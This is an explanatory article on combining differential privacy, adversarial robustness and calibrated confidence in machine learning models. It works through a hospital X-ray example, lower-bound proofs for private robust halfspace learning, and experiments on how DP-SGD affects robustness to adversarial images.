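# Privacy, adversarial robustness and calibrated uncertainty in one machine learning model

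## The three properties and how each is measured

Machine learning models that handle personal data often have to meet requirements beyond accuracy. Privacy means that a trained model reveals little about any one person whose data went into it. Adversarial robustness means that small, deliberate changes to the input don't change the model's answer. Calibrated uncertainty means that the confidence a model reports matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Each property has its own definitions and tests and, to a large extent, its own literature. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that they should be studied together because a method that improves one often damages another.

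Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on its past patients' chest X-rays to recognise pneumonia, and the model gives doctors a label and a confidence for every new image. Privacy means that a stranger can't use the model to work out that a woman whose X-ray is among the training images was a patient there. Adversarial robustness means that an attacker can't turn "healthy" into "pneumonia", for example to support a false insurance claim, by making a change to the image file that is too faint for a radiologist to notice. Calibrated uncertainty means that labels given with 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time, so a doctor can start treatment at 0.95, whereas at 0.6 she would probably order another scan.

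The EU's AI Act covers part of this list. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The article does not require calibrated confidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these duties until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

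### Differential privacy

One way to test the patient's privacy is a membership inference attack, in which someone with access to the model tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model is unusually confident on it. A successful attack proves that the model leaks information, but as Cresswell points out, a failed one proves very little, since a stronger attack might have worked.

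Differential privacy (DP) therefore leaves particular attacks out of its definition. Write M for the training procedure, which has to involve some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record, and let S be any set of possible results, for example all the trained networks that label a particular X-ray as pneumonia with more than 99% confidence. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

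Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

People call ε and δ the privacy budget, and smaller is stronger. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound runs both ways.

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the definition with an old survey trick. You are asked whether you have ever cheated in an exam, and you toss a coin in secret. If it lands heads, you answer truthfully. If it lands tails, you toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 0.75 and an honest person with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so the procedure has ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0. A single "yes" doesn't prove that you cheated, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of cheats from a large sample.

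ε is easy to misread because it is an exponent. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 20 at ε = 3 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's X-ray was in the data. Leaving δ aside, seeing the trained network can raise that to at most 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The bound at ε = 8 therefore allows the attacker near-certainty, and an ε in the thousands rules nothing out. These bounds are worst cases over all datasets and all outcomes. Real attacks may get nowhere near them, but researchers have to measure how near they get. According to Karmitsa and colleagues, analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics such as a mean and often relax this to 10 in deep learning.

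NIST, the US standards agency that has published guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make re-identification impossible. The definition of DP doesn't support that promise, because it only limits how much one record can change the probability of a given output.

The δ term allows for outright failure. Karmitsa and colleagues describe a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data with no noise. It satisfies the definition as soon as δ exceeds 1/n. With 50,000 patients, 1/n is 0.00002, so a δ as small as 0.0001 would still permit this procedure. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

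The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital protects single images and a patient contributed five, her guarantee is weaker. For δ = 0, ε grows in proportion to the number of images, so ε = 1 per image becomes ε = 5 for her, which allows her data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 150. User-level DP avoids this by protecting all of a patient's images together, but it requires more noise.

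### One step of private training

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights so as to lower the loss, with its sign reversed), and takes a small step. A single odd X-ray can have a very large gradient and drag the weights towards itself, which is a good way to memorise it. The standard private version, DP-SGD, changes this step. In the form that Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, set out, one step goes like this:

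1. Draw a random batch, letting each training image in independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each image in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation proportional to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step against the result.

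With C = 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.4 unchanged. After clipping, adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size. The privacy guarantee requires both steps, because an exact sum can still reveal whose data it includes, and an unclipped gradient can be too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide.

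Adding noise hurts learning because the noise can be larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. If the noise has standard deviation C in each coordinate and the network has a million weights, the noise vector has a length of roughly 1,000 C. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000 C, and reaches that only if they all point the same way. Larger batches and fewer trainable weights both help.

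Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the private data again. Composition is the rule for adding up the cost: mechanisms with budgets (ε₁, δ₁), (ε₂, δ₂) and so on have, together, at most the sum of the ε's and the sum of the δ's. The plain sum is usually far too pessimistic. Karmitsa and colleagues also give the "advanced" rule, under which k uses at ε each cost a total of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

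in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′. Take 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.00001. The plain sum is 100, which is close to worthless, while the advanced rule gives about 5.8. Accounting methods made for DP-SGD do better still, so two papers can report different ε's for the same training run just because they did the bookkeeping differently.

Privacy budgets add up when several analyses use the same people's data. If a hospital divides its records by department so that no patient appears in two departments, and analyses each department separately, the overall budget is the largest of the departments' budgets.

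The other important rule is post-processing, which says that anyone can compute anything from a private procedure's output without further privacy loss, as long as they do not go back to the private data. The hospital can publish the weights, query the network as often as it likes, compress it or let outsiders attack it, and the original (ε, δ) guarantee still holds. But if staff use the training X-rays again to adjust the network's confidence, that step counts toward the total privacy loss under composition.

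### Adversarial examples and certificates

For an image x with true label y, an adversarial example is an altered image x′ that lies within a radius r of x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r) and that the model does not label y. Some work limits the change to each pixel (the L∞ norm), and some limits the length of the whole change as a single vector (the L2 norm). The norm must be stated along with the radius, because the same r means something quite different in each.

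Attackers who have the weights can search for x′ in much the same way as training searches for weights. They compute how the loss changes with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bring the image back within r if it has moved too far, and repeat. Adversarial training uses this search as a defence. At every step, the training program runs the attack on each image and updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. This remains the most common defence, but Wu and colleagues note that it improves robustness only to known attacks. The network is trained on the altered images that one search method finds, and a different method may find others.

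This leaves two ways to measure robustness. Suppose the hospital tests the network on 1,000 X-rays, and it labels 850 correctly. A strong attack at radius r makes it mislabel 250 of those, so its accuracy under attack is 60%. The hospital also looks for a certificate for each image, which is a proof that the network gives the same answer everywhere within r. It finds one for 450 correctly labelled images, so the certified accuracy at radius r is 45%. The true share of images on which no attack can succeed is somewhere between 45% and 60%, because for 150 images both the attack and the proof failed, and it is unknown whether a different attack would succeed.

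The two figures cannot come in the opposite order. If a sound certificate covers a correctly labelled image, the network is right at every point within r, and whatever point the attacker picks is one of those. Every image that counts towards certified accuracy therefore also survives the attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A table in which certified accuracy is the higher of the two either contains an error or compares different models, test images, norms or radii. (Some certificates hold only with high probability, and these can produce a rare exception.)

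Randomized smoothing can prove robustness with very few assumptions about the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the X-ray, runs the network on each copy, and answers with the majority label. If an attacker shifts the image by an amount that is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies around the original and shifted images largely overlap. The vote shares can therefore change only by a limited amount, and a label with a large enough lead must still win. The certified radius, measured in the L2 norm, grows with σ and with the size of that lead. The method estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated high probability. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network on clean images. The network must also classify noisy X-rays accurately, because in an image with many thousands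 of pixels, almost none of the noisy copies are close to the original.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for each pixel, its value plus or minus r, and computes the lowest and highest value each neuron in the network could take. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its lowest possible value is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. If the network then sets negative values to zero, as most do, the range becomes 0 to 0.9 and passes to the next layer. The certificate is complete if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label. It requires no sampling and has no probability of failure.

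IBP does not track how neurons depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts the value above from an exact copy of it, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.9 to 0.9. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. So people generally include the bounds in the training loss, to produce networks whose bounds stay narrow.

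### Calibration and posteriors

A classifier's last layer usually produces positive scores that add up to one, but these scores need not behave like probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, define a calibrated forecast as one that has accuracy p on all the examples to which it gives confidence p. The strictest version applies this to the probabilities of all labels at once, which is hard to check when there are many labels, so the paper uses a weaker version that considers only the confidence in the top label.

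The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose the X-ray network makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

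A low ECE is easier to get than it sounds. If 10% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, a program that answers "healthy, 0.9" to every image is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of zero. It also misses every case. Errors can cancel inside a bin as well: a network that is always right about women at 0.9 confidence and right 80% of the time about an equal number of men looks perfect in that bin, though its confidence is too high for the men. The result also depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chose. (Conformal prediction avoids confidence scores as the final output and gives the doctor a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability.)

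Bayesian statistics comes at uncertainty from another side. Start with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the network's weights before seeing any data, and a likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed data if the weights were w. The posterior is the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

A Bayesian neural network keeps this distribution, or an approximation to it, and averages its predictions over it. If many settings of the weights explain the training X-rays equally well but disagree about a new one, the averaged probability falls near the middle of the range and the doctor sees low confidence. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for all but very small networks, so researchers either draw samples from it or fit a simpler distribution.

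An accurate posterior and good calibration are different properties. If the prior and likelihood match the process that produced the data, exact posterior predictions are calibrated on average over that process, but real models never match it exactly. Suppose the hospital's data contain ten nearly identical images of each patient, and the likelihood treats all ten as independent. The exact posterior then counts the same evidence ten times and is far too narrow, so the predictions can be badly overconfident even though every step of the computation was correct. A model can also be well calibrated without having a posterior at all, and this is common. For example, temperature scaling takes an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights and divides its raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out X-rays, after which the network's ECE may become very low.

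### What each property belongs to

The three definitions are compatible, since the program that always answers "healthy, 0.9" can trivially satisfy them all. If the 0.9 comes from a published national figure that also holds for this hospital, the program uses no patient data, so ε = 0. No change to an image can alter its answer, so its certified accuracy is 90% at every radius. Its ECE is zero. Any real conflict between the definitions therefore has to come from also asking the model to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

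The three definitions also apply to different things. Privacy is a property of the training procedure. Nobody can determine ε from the weights alone, since a private training run and a non-private one could produce the same weights. Robustness is a property of the finished model near a particular input, so it can hold for one X-ray and fail for the next. Once the weights are fixed, how they were trained does not affect it. Calibration is a property of the model over a population, so the same network can lose it when used at a hospital where pneumonia is rarer.

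None of the three properties implies another. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one training record can affect the weights, but it does not limit how much the trained network's output changes when a few pixels are altered. A network can keep the same prediction under small changes to every test image and still have memorised data about the patients it trained on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is averaged over ordinary X-rays, so a low ECE does not show that the network's confidence is calibrated on X-rays an attacker has altered.

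## A theorem: learning a linear classifier privately and robustly takes more data

A classifier that ignores its input can satisfy all three definitions, so any conflict between them has to show up in learning. In *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers, a very simple kind, and proved that a learner can need far more training examples to be both private and robust than to be either alone.

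An X-ray is a vector x of d pixel values, scaled so that its length is at most 1. A linear classifier, also called a halfspace, has one weight per pixel and outputs +1 ("pneumonia") if the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and −1 ("healthy") if it is negative. Its boundary is a flat surface that divides the space of images in two. The data have margin γ if some such boundary has every image on the correct side and at least γ away. An attacker who changes images by less than γ in the L2 norm can't push any of them across that boundary. So a perfectly robust classifier exists by assumption, and the learner only has to find one that is nearly as good.

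"Nearly as good" is defined using robust risk. The robust risk of a classifier h at radius r is the probability that a random labelled image (x, y) has some altered version within r that h does not label y. On any data with margin γ, a robust learner must, with high probability, output a classifier whose robust risk at radius 0.9γ is at most a small number α. If the radius were the full margin γ, a private learner that had to output a halfspace would fail with any finite number of examples.

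A learner is proper if it always outputs a halfspace, and improper if it may output any function. Lower bounds for improper learners are stronger because they also apply to proper learners.

### How many examples each requirement takes

Pure DP means δ = 0, and approximate DP allows a small positive δ. The table gives orders of magnitude for fixed ε and α, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, when d is at least 1/γ². The last column assumes a 100 × 100 pixel image (d = 10,000) and γ = 0.1.

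| Requirement | Order of examples | d = 10,000, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Robustness alone | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Privacy alone, pure or approximate | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Robustness and pure DP | d | 10,000 |
| Robustness and approximate DP | √d/γ | 1,000 (proper learners) |

The number of examples needed depends on the number of pixels only when the learner must be both private and robust. A learner that only has to be private can manage with few examples by projecting the images at random onto about 1/γ² dimensions, where they keep nearly the same margin, and doing all its noisy learning there. But an attacker can still change all 10,000 pixels. A weight vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions has a length of about √(10,000/100) = 10 when converted to pixel weights. The distance from an image to the boundary is its score divided by that length, so a margin of 0.1 in the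 small space is only about 0.01 in the original image, which makes the classifier easy to fool even though it is accurate and private.

### Why pure privacy forces order d examples

Ghazi and colleagues use a packing argument to prove that no pure-DP method can do better than the random projection. The argument constructs a huge number of learning problems, no two of which can share a solution.

The proof uses unit vectors w₁, …, w_K in d-dimensional space that are nearly perpendicular to each other, meaning that the inner product of any two lies between −0.01 and 0.01. At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but K can grow exponentially with d.

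Each direction wᵢ gets its own data distribution. Distribution i puts probability one half on the point 1.01γ·wᵢ with label +1 and one half on the point −1.01γ·wᵢ with label −1. The halfspace with weights wᵢ classifies both points with margin 1.01γ, so the learner has to succeed on this distribution.

Suppose that one classifier h were good enough for two of the distributions, i and j. Because α is below one half, h must classify both points of each distribution correctly. So h must answer +1 everywhere within 0.9γ of 1.01γ·wᵢ, and −1 everywhere within 0.9γ of −1.01γ·wⱼ. The midpoint of these two points is about 0.72γ from each, so it lies in both regions, and h would have to label it both +1 and −1. No function can do that, whether or not it is a halfspace, so the bound covers improper learners too.

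This step requires robustness. A halfspace whose weights point midway between wᵢ and wⱼ labels all four points correctly, at a distance of about 0.71γ from the boundary. That distance is enough for a learner that only has to be accurate, but it is less than the 0.9γ that robustness requires here.

Privacy comes in last. Let Gᵢ be the set of classifiers that are good enough for distribution i. Given n examples from that distribution, the learner outputs something in Gᵢ with probability at least 0.1 (the proof works even for a learner this unreliable). Take the examples away one at a time. Under pure DP, each removal can shrink the probability by a factor of e^ε at most, so with no data at all the learner still outputs a member of Gᵢ with probability at least 0.1·e^(−εn). This holds for every i. Since the sets don't overlap, the K probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

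K · 0.1 · e^(−εn) ≤ 1, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.1·K)/ε.

K is exponential in d, so log K is proportional to d, and n must be at least of order d/ε. This is because a learner with no data has to divide its probability among all K answers, and each example can multiply the right answer's probability by at most e^ε.

The constant in "order d" is well below 1. The two regions still overlap when the inner products are as large as about 0.58, and a packing with that looser condition gives roughly n ≥ 0.2·d/ε. For the 10,000-pixel image at ε = 1, this bound is about 2,000 examples, so the figures in the table are useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning a study.

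The exponential mechanism matches this lower bound. It picks a weight vector at random, and each vector's probability falls exponentially with the number of training examples that the vector fails to classify with margin 0.95γ. Ghazi and colleagues show that this method needs only order d/ε examples when d is at least 1/γ².

### Allowing a small δ

The packing argument fails when δ is positive, because each removal can then also subtract δ from the probability. The probabilities in the argument are around e^(−εn), much smaller than any δ in normal use.

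For approximate DP, Ghazi and colleagues instead start from a theorem of Steinke and Ullman, one of a family inspired by fingerprinting codes, which are used to trace pirated copies. The theorem concerns a sample of vectors whose d entries are all +1 or −1, each entry with its own hidden bias. If the sample has fewer than order √d vectors, no private algorithm can output a vector that points noticeably towards their mean. But if the vectors all have label +1 and a halfspace with weight vector w classifies most of them with a large margin, then ⟨w, x⟩ is large on average, so w must point towards the mean. Robust private learning at a constant margin therefore takes at least order √d examples.

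To show that a smaller margin makes the task harder, the proof splits the pixels into blocks. With d = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, there are about 100 blocks of 100 pixels. Each block has an independent copy of the hard problem, and every example belongs to one block. A single halfspace must divide the unit length of its weight vector among the blocks, which reduces the margin to about γ. To be robust overall, it must solve the problem in most blocks, which takes about √100 = 10 examples per block, or about 1,000 in total. In general, there are about 1/γ² blocks of γ²d pixels, so the total is about (1/γ²) · √(γ²d) = √d/γ.

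The argument depends on reading an answer off the weight vector, so it covers only proper learners. For improper learners, the paper's best lower bound is 1/γ², which leaves a gap between 100 and 1,000 examples in the worked case. The bound also lacks the expected factor of 1/ε.

The algorithm that nearly meets it is a noisy version of the perceptron, a classic method for training linear classifiers. Each round goes like this:

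1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Find those that the current halfspace doesn't classify correctly with margin 0.95γ.
3. Stop if a noisy count of them is low enough.
4. Otherwise add each such example, multiplied by its label, to the weights, and add Gaussian noise.

Without noise, and with m such examples in each batch, every round raises the inner product of the weights with the ideal direction by at least γm. Once the weights are long enough, their length grows by at most 0.96γm per round. An inner product with a unit vector can't exceed the length, so the process must stop after order 1/γ² rounds. The same argument holds with noise as long as m is somewhat larger than √d + 1/γ. Each batch holds a fraction of about γ of the data, so the total number of examples needed is of order (√d + 1/γ)/γ, or 1,100 in the worked case. An older private method needs about as many examples but far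 more computation.

Ghazi and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two handwritten-digit datasets, MNIST and USPS. On MNIST they compared it with convolutional networks trained by DP-SGD, at ε = 0.5, 1 and 2. At ε = 0.5 the two had similar accuracy on clean images, but the networks' accuracy fell much faster as the adversarial changes to the images grew. At ε = 1 and 2 the networks were more accurate on clean images but less accurate under larger changes. If anything, the comparison favors the networks, because a formula gives guaranteed accuracy for the linear classifiers, while the networks were tested against only one attack. But the networks weren't trained to resist attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that linear classifiers beat networks that are.

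### What gradient descent adds

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied the same kind of data but asked how quickly training reduces the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, they derived upper bounds on the training loss after t steps of gradient descent.

In ordinary training, the main term of the bound is proportional to (log t/γ)²/t. Adversarial training at radius r replaces γ with γ − r. With γ = 0.1 and r = 0.09, this makes the term about 100 times larger. Private training adds two terms proportional to d times the variance of the noise, and one of them does not shrink with more steps unless the step size shrinks too. Combining private and adversarial training changes the bound in both ways, almost independently. Hayes and colleagues don't claim that the bounds are tight, so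 the bounds don't prove that the combination is hard, as the packing argument does. They do suggest that the difficulty in practice comes from having many pixels and from attacks nearly as large as the margin.

A second analysis concerns curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises around the best weights. For the adversarial loss, the curvature is r/(2‖w‖), so it increases with a larger attack size r or a shorter weight vector w. Clipping gradients tends to keep the weight vector short. In two sets of 2,500 linear models trained on MNIST, larger attacks were associated with sharper curvature. So was tighter clipping in one set and smaller ε in the other. The sharper solutions tended to have lower test accuracy.

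They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, with ε = 3.8 for the private ones. Accuracy on clean test images was 99.03% with ordinary training, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with private training and 94.43% with both. Privacy lowered accuracy by 2.9 points without adversarial training and by 4.8 points with it. The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but MNIST is an easy dataset and each figure describes a single model.

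### Later theory

Many private image classifiers now start from a network pre-trained on public images, and train only its last layer, a linear classifier on p features, on the private data. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the features separate the classes almost perfectly, the number of private examples needed does not depend on p. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to r at test time, the paper's bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of p·r once p·r exceeds 1. With 1,000 features and r = 0.01, the factor is 10. The bound grows because private training leaves a small random error in every weight, and the attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. Random shifts of the same size would require no extra examples in this case.

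A weaker kind of privacy can remove the dependence on d. In *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) protect each attribute of a record, such as a pixel, instead of the whole record. Learning a robust halfspace then takes on the order of 1/γ⁴ examples, however large d is. At γ = 0.1 that is 10,000, which saves nothing in the worked case and helps only for larger images. The guarantee for a whole record can also be d times weaker than for one attribute, which would leave an X-ray patient with almost no guarantee.

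Without a robustness requirement, privacy can require few extra examples in other settings as well. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) gives a private algorithm for Gaussian inputs whose error is at most a constant times the best halfspace's error, plus α. It needs on the order of d/α² + d/(εα) examples. At α = 0.05 and ε = 1, these terms are 400d and 20d, so privacy adds about 5%. The packing proof uses artificial two-point distributions, so its lower bound may not apply to Gaussian data.

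For halfspaces on a finite grid, *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026) describes the number of extra examples needed as unresolved even for privacy alone. As in the robust case, the known lower bound is higher for proper learners.

These results all concern linear classifiers, though Wang and colleagues analyze ones on top of a deep network. The 2021 theorem covers changes measured in the L2 norm and leaves the L∞ case open. It also puts no condition on confidence, so it doesn't show how much more data, if any, calibration would require.

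### Robustness to corrupted training data

The halfspace theorem assumes clean training data and an adversary who alters images after training. It therefore doesn't contradict well-known results such as *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022), which turns robust methods into private ones. That paper's abstract also uses the term "adversarial robustness", but the adversary it considers tampers with the training data.

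Suppose the hospital wants to use this conversion to publish the median age of its pneumonia patients, which is 61. It first gives every possible answer a score, the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make that answer the median. If moving the median to 64 takes 40 changes, then 64 has a score of 40. The hospital then publishes an answer chosen at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2). At ε = 0.5, 64 is about 22,000 times less likely than 61. The procedure is private because replacing one patient changes each score by at most 1. It is accurate because the median resists bad records, so answers far from the truth need many changes and are very unlikely.

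Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found the same construction. They prove that when the quantity to estimate has few dimensions, the best error under ε-DP is essentially the best error any algorithm can guarantee when about 1/ε records are corrupted. Privacy also gives robustness, because under ε-DP, changing 1/ε records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses both directions of this link, one to build private algorithms and the other to prove that some private tasks are computationally hard.

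The equivalence has limits. In d dimensions, the general conversion can lose a factor of d. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone is not enough for privacy: privacy has to hold for every dataset, including strange ones, and it has to hide ordinary records as well as outliers. Privacy and robustness are even less compatible in distributed training, where some participants may send corrupted updates. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that more privacy improves generalisation in this setting when privacy is already strong, but harms it when privacy is weak.

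None of this contradicts the halfspace theorem. Privacy and resistance to corrupted records both depend on how much the output of training differs between two similar datasets, while robustness to adversarial examples depends on how much one trained classifier's answers differ between two similar images.

Test-time robustness does provide a kind of privacy for the people whose data the model classifies. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Privacy* that if a classifier gives the same label everywhere within distance r of an input, someone who sees only the label can't tell that input from its neighbours. This protects a patient whose X-ray a hospital submits to the model, but it gives no differential privacy guarantee to the patients in the training data.

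## Does private training make networks easier to fool?

The halfspace theorem is about how much data a private and robust learner needs, and it doesn't cover the effect of switching an ordinary neural network from normal training to DP-SGD. Researchers who measured this effect got conflicting results. Much of the disagreement comes from the attacks they chose and from two training settings that have no effect on ε.

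### The first measurements

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST twice, once normally and once with DP-SGD. The private version used a clipping limit of C = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.3C, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 0.000001. The normal network classified 99.1% of clean images correctly, and the private one 96.5%.

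The accuracy gap between the normal and private networks grew under attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by r in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The gap reached 15.4 points at r = 0.12. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated search that adversarial training normally uses, left the normal network with 80.4% accuracy and the private one with 60.9% when run for 40 steps at r = 0.1. At r = 0.3, both networks had close to zero accuracy.

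The private network's decision boundary also lay about 15% closer to the test images on average. The network performed poorly on images with ordinary damage too. Fog reduced its accuracy to 27.0%, compared with 91.6% for the normal network.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the clean accuracies were 81.3% and 70.1%. Tursynbek and colleagues considered that gap too wide for a fair comparison under attack, so they compared only the shape and distance of the boundary. The private network's boundary was about 11% closer. The distance figures need some caution, because the paper reports the normal network's average distance as 0.268 in L∞ and 0.178 in L2. L∞ measures the largest change to any one pixel and L2 measures the length of the whole change, so the L∞ distance can't be larger than the L2 distance, and at least one of the two figures is wrong or mislabelled.

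They also varied clipping and noise separately. More noise made the network less robust. The effect of clipping is harder to isolate because DP-SGD's noise is proportional to the clipping threshold C, so a larger C preserves more of each gradient but also adds more noise. Tighter clipping reduced robustness when they held the noise fixed, but when the noise grew with C as usual, a larger C reduced robustness.

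The one exception was at C = 3 or more, where accuracy under strong FGSM attacks levelled off, and did so at a higher level as C increased. Privacy seemed to help at these settings, and the paper suggests that noisy gradients may lead training to better weights.

### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If that gradient is zero or erratic, it gives them no useful direction, and they can fail to find an adversarial example even when one is very close. This is called gradient masking. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger argue in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) that it probably explains the exception.

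Attack results can reveal gradient masking. On a network with useful gradients, an attack should succeed more often with more steps or a larger r, and attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't. If the success rate levels off below 100%, or an attack without gradients does better, the network may only look robust.

Boenisch and colleagues trained two small network designs on MNIST and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network. Besides PGD they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that works, and the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original, checking only that the label stays wrong. These are the results for one of the two designs, with both distances in the L2 norm:

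| Training | Boundary Attack success at r = 1 | Change Carlini–Wagner needed for 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| Noise 1.3C, C = 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| Noise 1.3C, C = 10 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
| Noise 2C, C = 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| Noise 3C, C = 10 | 93.6% | 0.50 |

PGD's success rate against the last two networks levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, so they would seem fairly robust if tested with PGD alone. But the Boundary Attack fooled them almost every time. Private networks also had more gradients of exactly zero than normal networks, and in this design their nonzero gradients ranged from −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 for normal networks.

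The team then deliberately chose settings that would cause masking. On three such networks, Carlini–Wagner needed larger changes (1.34 to 1.82) than on the normal network, which made them look more robust. But the Boundary Attack at r = 1 succeeded on 95.3%, 80.7% and 82.7% of images on these networks. The rise from 19% to 95% is in the Boundary Attack's success rate. Cresswell describes it as an increase in membership inference, but the paper contains no membership inference experiment.

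Boenisch and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD reduces robustness, but the results with C = 1 are mixed. In the design shown above, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed slightly larger changes to fool the private networks with C = 1 than to fool the normal one. In the other design it needed smaller changes, for example 1.06 instead of 1.21 at noise 1.3C.

The second and third rows of the table also show the main point of the later reply. Raising the clipping limit C from 1 to 10 increased the Boundary Attack's success from 21.6% to 86.9%, but the privacy guarantee ε stayed the same because the noise is 1.3 times the clipping limit in both rows.

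### The same ε with different settings

*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) responds to the claim that private training makes networks easier to fool. The privacy parameter ε depends on the ratio of the noise to the clipping limit C, the batch size and the number of steps. If that ratio stays fixed, a developer can change C without changing ε. The developer can also change the learning rate, because it only scales each step after the noise is added.

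The main experiment used a network pretrained on unlabeled public images, with only a final linear layer trained on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. The attack was 20 steps of PGD at r = 2/255 in the L∞ norm.

| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Normal | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
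| Normal | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Normal | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |

Raising the private learning rate from 1/64 to 1/2 gained 3 points of clean accuracy but lost 54 points under attack. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the least robust of these private models. The difference was even larger at r = 4/255, where private models with ε = 2 scored 68.9% with settings chosen for robustness and 0.16% with settings chosen for clean accuracy. The best normal model scored 53.6% at the same r.

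This shows that we can learn little about the effect of privacy itself by comparing one private network with one normal network, but it doesn't show that privacy improves robustness. Bu and Zhang could tune two settings for the private models (C and the learning rate) but only one for the normal models. All six of their attacks also use gradients, so none is the kind of test that exposed the masked networks on MNIST. Masking is less likely here because the private and normal models share all their earlier layers, but a Boundary Attack would have been a useful check.

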